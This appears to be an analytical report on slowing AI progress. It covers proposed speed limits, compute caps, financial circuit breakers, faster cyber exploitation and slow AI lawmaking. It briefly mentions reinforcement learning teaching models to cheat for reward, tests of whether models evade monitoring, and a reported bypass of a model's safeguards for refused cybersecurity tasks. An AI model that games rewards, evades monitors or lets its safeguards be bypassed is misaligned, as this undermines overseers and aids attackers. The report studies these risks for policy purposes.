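On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic itself moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and held back general release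 of some new models.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as that. The criticism is fair, but the delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

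Before Anthropic stopped, OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. She doubts that companies will pause for long, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and staff. OpenAI's own safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

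### A speed limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the losses of the company's models on a set of its own code. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to the following probabilities.

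| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown, but Pachocki expects major new ones |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to train models below a set loss until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would also apply to a model that reached that loss with less computation.

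Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected on 4 December that loss misses too much. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index are 127, 142.5 and 149. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

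Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed practice tasks can teach a model to cheat to raise its score. He would combine several safeguards, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a waiting period before companies use a new model to build its successor.

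Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. But loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might work better now.

Pachocki himself lists the neglect of later training as a weakness. He also says that loss is hard to compare between companies, does not correspond to any useful task and has an unknown minimum. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still supports the idea. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat, by building a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler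 ones. The group also thinks that later training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

### Three days or a year

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain. The first three estimates come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

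| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
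| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | the intelligence explosion | about a year |

The training delay has so little effect because research continues during it. If final training runs take about a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, leaving those chips idle for 42 days would lose about four days' worth of its research compute, and Anthropic can use them for experiments instead. The run can also start with methods improved by six more weeks of research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

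The cap would remove most of a company's research compute and keep the share used for research low. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable. A cap of 15 per cent cuts that by a factor of 4.3, and the company has to use the rest for customers, safety research and other purposes. If it quadruples its chips every year, it will take about a year to get back to the same amount of research compute. At the industry's 2.5-fold annual growth, it would take 19 months. The Chinese lag suggests a shorter delay of roughly seven months, since a 4.3-fold cut is about two doublings.

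A year is therefore plausible, but only if the cap starts in January 2027, before AI has automated much more of the research, and companies really are spending around two-thirds of their compute on improving capabilities. Progress must also depend heavily on compute for experiments, which the economic models leave open, and companies must comply with the cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, label it as capabilities work or not, and let an auditor check the totals. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, capabilities work could take up about 21 per cent of compute under a 15 per cent cap.

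Even a year is only a third of the time a government may need to bring a rule into force. Larsen and Dean accept that a year is most likely not enough and want to use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

### The case against slowing

Slower AI would delay its risks but also its benefits, such as the new cures and cheap robotic labour that Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The Institute for Progress, for which they write, isn't sure pacing would do more good than harm, because a government could regulate badly or a few companies could use the rules against competitors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore want to prepare first, with measures that would be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. If it becomes dangerous, they would shift companies' resources away from the riskiest research,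 much as Larsen and Dean propose. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any speed limit hard to define.

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up, which is partly why Amodei opposes a full pause. But if Chinese laboratories gain half a year by following American ones, they will also slow down when the American ones do. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release might leave the gap unchanged, because Chinese laboratories would also wait longer for new models to copy. This argument works for a slowdown of months, but Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and therefore requires an agreement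 with China.

A slowdown can also lead to faster progress later. Under a cap on research, companies would keep adding chips, and if the cap ended suddenly, they could move all of them back to research. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists two conditions for such a rebound: the restriction must end or fail abruptly, and AI must be able to return quickly to where it would have been without the restriction. Larsen and colleagues think the time gained can still be worth it, especially if governments lift the cap gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate to a complete pause, because nobody knows when extra time will be most useful.

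## Case histories: machines that already act faster than people

Slowing the growth of AI would not affect machines that already act faster than people can react. Stock markets have had such machines for more than fifteen years and control them mainly with limits that people set in advance and computers enforce. Organisations that defend computer networks now have a similar problem, because attackers often use a newly published flaw within days or hours, while most organisations take weeks to fix it.

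### Reflexes, clock cycles and words

A simple reflex takes about a quarter of a second. An AI chip running at 2 gigahertz goes through 500 million clock cycles in that time, but each cycle accomplishes very little. To write one token, a language model has to read from memory every parameter it uses for that token. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion. If each takes up one byte, reading them at the H100's memory bandwidth takes about 11 milliseconds:

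37 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.011 seconds

One token therefore takes more than 20 million clock cycles. The model writes about 90 tokens a second, or about 17 words in the time a reflex takes. Providers can speed up the model by spreading its parameters over several chips that read them in parallel.

Completing a task takes a model far longer than generating one token. At 90 tokens a second, a model that needs 30,000 tokens of reasoning would take five and a half minutes to write them, and it may also have to run programs and wait for other computers. A slower model that needs only one attempt can finish before a faster one that needs three. Clock speed is a poor predictor of how soon a system finishes a job.

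Trading programs react much faster than people because they do much less. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, mention a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds, about 300,000 times as fast as a human reflex. They note that programs this fast have to be fairly simple and can use little information about the past. People need time to notice what is happening before they can react. Even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate.

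### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning.

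| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund starts an automatic program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, begin to sell; the price falls 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
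| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1% of their morning level; the exchange's computer stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and soon rises |
| about 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This created a feedback loop. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, the program's target would rise from 9,000 to 18,000, even if no new buyer had appeared. The fund sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, using a mixture of manual and automatic trading, had taken it more than five hours. Officials identified the fund as Waddell & Reed, according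 to a newspaper article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although their selling made it worse.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the five-second pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter or change orders. According to its testimony, the E-Mini rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the three minutes after trading resumed. The company has an interest in this explanation, but the sequence of events supports it. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began and sold them while the price was rising, so an end to its selling can't explain the recovery. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too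 short after major news.

The pause covered only the E-Mini, and trading in individual shares then broke down. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew, and others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

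Sell orders kept arriving, and the only bids left for some of them were placeholders of a penny, which dealers had entered only because the rules required them to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices. The exchange's pause had stopped both buying and selling, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sellers remained.

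People mainly struggled to understand what was happening. The steepest part of the E-Mini's fall lasted four and a half minutes, about a thousand times as long as a reflex, but people needed longer to find out whether it was safe to buy.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the mistake cost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and nearly bankrupted it.

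Knight had installed new code incorrectly on the system that sends customers' orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the system made more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, while processing 212 small customer orders. That is about 1,500 trades a second, or over 300 in the time of a human reflex.

Someone could still have stopped the loss in its first minute by switching off the right system, but nobody knew which one it was. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent emails that mentioned an error in the system. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that nobody acted on them.

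The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those customers had placed. This simple automatic check could have stopped trading once 212 orders had turned into several thousand. An SEC rule already required trading firms to have safeguards of this kind. The rule was adequate, but Knight had not put it into practice.

### Price jumps that last less than a second

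The Flash Crash was unusually large, but much shorter crashes and spikes are common. Johnson and colleagues, who published a version of their study in 2013, looked for them in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted an event when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or at least 12 per trading day. They show one crash and one spike that each lasted 25 milliseconds, a tenth as long as a human reflex.

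The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made events rarer by the same factor. When the researchers included shorter events, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

Their explanation uses a model in which N traders choose among strategies based on the last m price movements. There are 2^(m+1) different strategies, so if m is 3, 100 traders share 16 strategies, about six to each. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell together, so in a crowded market like this one the typical price swing grows in proportion to N. If there are far more strategies than traders, the swing grows only with the square root of N, so four times as many traders make it only twice as large. Johnson and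 colleagues expect the crowded case at short timescales because fast programs have to be simple.

The events are better established than the explanation. The researchers had no data on who traded and acknowledge that others may explain the events differently. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found that liquidity was the main factor. When few orders are waiting, a single large order can use up the best offers and push the price through many steps. A computer would execute that order in milliseconds even if a person decided to place it, so a fast price jump doesn't prove that machines were reacting to each other.

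The data are also a problem at this scale because exchanges report trades with different delays. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows such delays for one company's shares over half a second. Some apparent price sequences could therefore partly reflect the order in which reports arrived.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest a link to the financial crisis, since the ten stocks with the most events were all issued by financial institutions. This is weak evidence, because bank shares were unusually volatile in those years and would have crossed a fixed 0.8 per cent threshold more often in any case.

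### Do circuit breakers work?

After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. It later lowered the first threshold for pausing the whole market from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent. The crash had not reached the old threshold. The table shows the stock-market rules in force in March 2020, from Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), and a rule for futures trading after the stock market closes, from CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

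| Market | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares | 7% or 13% fall in a day | 15-minute halt, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| All US shares | 20% fall in a day | no more trading that day |
| One share | price leaves a band around its five-minute average | trading limits, then a pause |
| Index futures after the close | move of more than 3.5% within an hour | two-minute pause |

A computer applies the limit within milliseconds, and the halt then gives people minutes to check the news, their systems and their finances. The band for a single share follows its recent average price, so the share can fall a long way over several hours without a halt, but not in a few seconds.

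The 7 per cent limit stopped the American market four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. The market reopened after 15 minutes each time and never reached the 13 per cent limit. On the first three of those days the S&P 500 closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12 per cent. These losses don't show that the halts failed, because a halt can't cancel bad news. In 2021 a working group of exchanges, brokers and investors concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, some of its members ran the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without halts.

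A badly chosen limit can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The limits closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the government suspended them. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so the first halt signalled that the second was near. Circuit breakers probably help against errors and runaway programs, but the evidence that they calm a frightened market is mixed.

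### Attackers and patches in 2026

Cyber defence is also a race between automatic action and human response. When a software maker releases a fix, or patch, for a security flaw, attackers try to use the flaw before organisations install the patch. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and about seven in 2025. AI probably explains only a small part of that fall, because systems that could find serious flaws on their own became common only in 2025. Over the latest year, the median time organisations took to fully install a patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

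Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) gives a much shorter average of under 20 hours, from the website Zero Day Clock, but also refers readers to a critic of the data. Any recent average is biased towards speed, because it can't yet include a flaw that became public last month and that attackers will first use next year. It also leaves out flaws that nobody ever exploits.

SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports a test in which researchers using Claude Code had a working attack 51 minutes after a patch appeared, though the AI had some human help. The researcher in charge thought an expert without AI would have needed at least two days. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a real campaign against users of PaperCut, a program that manages printing. The attacker broke into the first victim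 less than four hours after starting work and eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. But the attacker did not start until four days after the flaw became public, so patching within three days would have been in time. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of the organisations identified.

A patch can also come too late even if everyone installs it at once. Attackers tried to use a set of flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, four days before its developers released a patch in October 2026. Developers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but secrecy would be much less useful if AI agents could find the flaw from little more than a rumour. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents did this.

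Defenders also have more to fix. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by major organisations in June, over three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. This is partly good news, because AI companies have been helping software makers find flaws before attackers do. But each flaw still needs a patch, and somebody has to install it.

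On 10 June 2026, CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, ordered federal agencies to rank security flaws by urgency. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: whether the system is open to the internet, whether an attack can run automatically, whether it gives the attacker control, and whether attackers already use the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into that category, while 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. One reason for the order, according to CISA (2026), is that AI may further reduce the time defenders have. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

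Three days is still far longer than 51 minutes. SC Media's article therefore recommends temporary measures, such as switching off the affected feature until staff have tested the patch. Like a trading halt, this gives people time to repair the system safely. It is quick enough only if managers have decided beforehand who may switch the feature off.

### Official warnings and Epoch AI's polls

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In November the NCSC reported a noticeable rise since September in attacks using automatic tools. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that these attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords,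 rather than new flaws or known flaws without patches. The tools can find these old weaknesses in minutes. Better passwords, rather than faster patching, would have stopped the attacks, however fast the tools worked.

The FBI has also warned that attackers are using AI to search systems and steal data faster than people easily could, according to the Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* reports that the FBI found one AI tool can cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to less than three hours. That is the tool's fastest time, and the FBI gave no average.

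Polls of American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share affected by cyber incidents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This makes a sudden wave of attacks on the public over the summer unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the attacks that worry the agencies, which are mainly on organisations and, in Britain, began to rise only in September. Polls also miss small changes. Two polls of a thousand people each, for example, could not reliably distinguish 10 per cent from 12.

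### Which limits go out of date

The stock market's 7 per cent limit has lasted since 2013, even though trading computers have become faster, because it depends on how far prices fall, not on how fast the machines are. The check that Knight lacked would also have lasted, because 212 customer orders should not become 4 million trades at any computer speed.

A patching deadline becomes outdated much faster because it has to keep up with attackers. The average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to seven in 2025, halving about every 2.2 years. At that rate it would drop below three days in 2028, but if Zero Day Clock is right, it already has. More capable AI can also find flaws that earlier systems missed, so staff who could meet the deadline for a few urgent patches a month may be unable to meet it for dozens.

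CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting its deadlines. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. On that estimate, by the time agencies comply with deadlines designed for the best models of the day, attackers will nearly be able to download models that hack as well as those did.

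## Records of lawmaking and adoption: how fast institutions respond

AI laws have taken between one and nearly seven years to get from proposal to practice. Governments can act within hours when they already have the legal power, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government did not publish its criteria or reasons. Slow lawmaking matters less where AI's effects are also slow. Many of its economic effects probably will be, because only about a quarter of American businesses use AI. The main exceptions are cyberattacks and AI research, which don't depend on wide adoption.

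### Why rules tend to come late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can change a new technology's course cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have arranged their lives and investments around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. City planners could easily have limited cars in 1910, but no one had yet seen a motorway jam, and by 1970 millions of people lived too far from work to manage without a car.

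Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if parliaments could legislate overnight, because they would still have to guess what to legislate about. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is more concerned with speed, and calls this the pacing problem. He argues that many statutes assume a technology will stay much as it was when legislators wrote them, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. If he is right that these institutions have slowed, the gap between technology and law would widen even if technology advanced at a constant rate.

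The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives several examples of late rules from American history. Congress created the SEC in 1934, five years after the stock market crashed. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Coal dust harmed miners in much the same way for a century, so the delay in that case was not due to fast-changing technology, and mine owners had strong reasons to resist rules. A late rule is therefore weak evidence that a technology moved too fast, and quicker procedures don't help if nobody in power wants to use them.

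### Amodei's case for binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei applied Collingridge's dilemma to his own industry. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre.

According to Amodei, Anthropic could foresee in 2023 and 2024 that AI might help someone make biological weapons, but not exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policy, which is easier to rewrite than a law. Amodei says that if a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, unimportant items can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing.

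Anthropic therefore supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, hoping this would help lawmakers write better rules later. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block unsafe models, much as it can ground unsafe aircraft. He worries that even the governments now willing to act are at least a year behind.

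The proposal has its own pacing problem because it would select models for testing by a training-compute threshold, which better algorithms would soon make obsolete. Amodei also runs a company that the rules would cover, and the Los Angeles Times warns that AI executives welcome regulation mainly when they have designed it.

Some lawyers worry more about acting too early. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) criticises proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases hourly, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether these reminders work, and users may learn to ignore important notices too. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and better collection of data on whether laws work. California's SB 53 has a milder provision, under which the state's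 technology department recommends updates to the law's definitions every year. Such provisions help keep an existing law current, but they don't help a legislature pass its first one.

### A century of change in ten years

To show how rapid progress would affect decisions, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine all the scientific, technological and political changes from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Scientists would test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

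The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If people had also sped up tenfold, history would have run the same course in a tenth of the time. To illustrate the danger, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century has its normal length but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People would have to make the same decisions with far less time to understand them.

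The thought experiment doesn't show that such an acceleration is coming, so MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for that from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. If AI did as much research as all human researchers in one year, and each contribution counted as 1 unit, total effort would rise from 2 units that year to about 26 the next.

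Discoveries would increase more slowly than research effort, and at different rates across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development and particle physics to speed up much less than mathematics or computer science. A uniform tenfold acceleration is therefore unlikely. Institutions would face the fastest change in the fields that depend least on physical experiments, such as AI research.

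### How long AI laws have taken

The table gives the number of months from each rule's first formal proposal to the date it takes effect. The last two columns show how much a quantity would grow in that time if it grew fivefold a year, as training compute does, or at the pace of Moore's law.

| Rule | Proposed | Takes effect | Months | At fivefold a year | At Moore's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
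| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | 190× | 3.1× |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 | 420× | 3.7× |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 940× | 4.4× |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 | 40,000× | 10× |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 5× | 1.4× |
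| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 19× | 1.9× |
| Federal bills on frontier AI | 2026 | not passed | – | – | – |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases about 190 times over that period (5^3.25). The actual increase was similar. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model in April 2021, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest run known in 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵, roughly 160 times as much. At Moore's pace, compute would have increased about threefold, which legislators have coped with before.

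This growth made only part of the Commission's draft obsolete. The draft sorted AI mainly by use, and its strict requirements for systems that screen job applicants, for example, make sense whatever model does the screening. But it had almost nothing on models that can do many kinds of work. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the law. Those rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and training compute grew by a factor of about 70 in that time.

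After passing the law, the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply.

American states have been quicker, partly because their laws require less. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took twelve months, and legislators added its main safety provisions only about halfway through. But much of the debate had already taken place in 2024, when the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took 23 months. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits, but not until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's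 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, they would start at the end of 2028. At the present rate, training compute would have grown another elevenfold by then.

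### The nineteen-day withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

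The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Two weeks later, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

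The Commerce Department could act this fast because it used export-control powers that Congress had already granted, so it needed no vote or public consultation. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the order was an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anthropic also controlled all access to its models, so it could turn them off worldwide, which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

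Customers lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, and outsiders can't tell what they gained from the shutdown. The government disclosed no specific threat, and Anthropic said that other models already on the market could do the same things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The damage may also last longer than the shutdown. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could turn AI off overnight, both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it would be harmed.

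Governments can act quickly and still publish their rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but wants them to publish what triggers a review. For decades, officials who controlled encryption exports kept their own testing methods secret but published the key lengths that required a licence, so companies could work out in advance whether the rules covered them.

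Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, with a deadline of 1 August. According to Just Security, he could not lawfully have made it compulsory without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the system in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered. Two months is fast for a new government procedure, but companies can't prepare for the system without seeing its rules.

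Quick fixes can also make later lawmaking harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare laws stretched to fit new purposes to hasty patches to old software, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency with powers designed for AI. Creating the agency would take longer than sending a letter, but it could then act quickly under rules that companies already know.

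### Vaccines in eleven months

Covid-19 vaccine development shows that a slow public procedure can become much faster in an emergency. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American drug regulator, the FDA, authorised the first vaccine that December. By Amodei's figures, a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

Much of the preparation dated from before the pandemic. Congress had created a procedure for emergency authorisation years earlier, and researchers had worked on the new type of vaccine for decades. Governments then paid companies to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. This cost billions of dollars, some of it spent on vaccines that failed. Regulators also accepted less evidence than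 usual on long-term safety, since half of the participants in the main trial had been followed for about two months or less.

Even so, some routine delays remained. The FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Forethought suggests that one reason may have been a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Congress or the FDA could have removed that delay beforehand with almost no downside.

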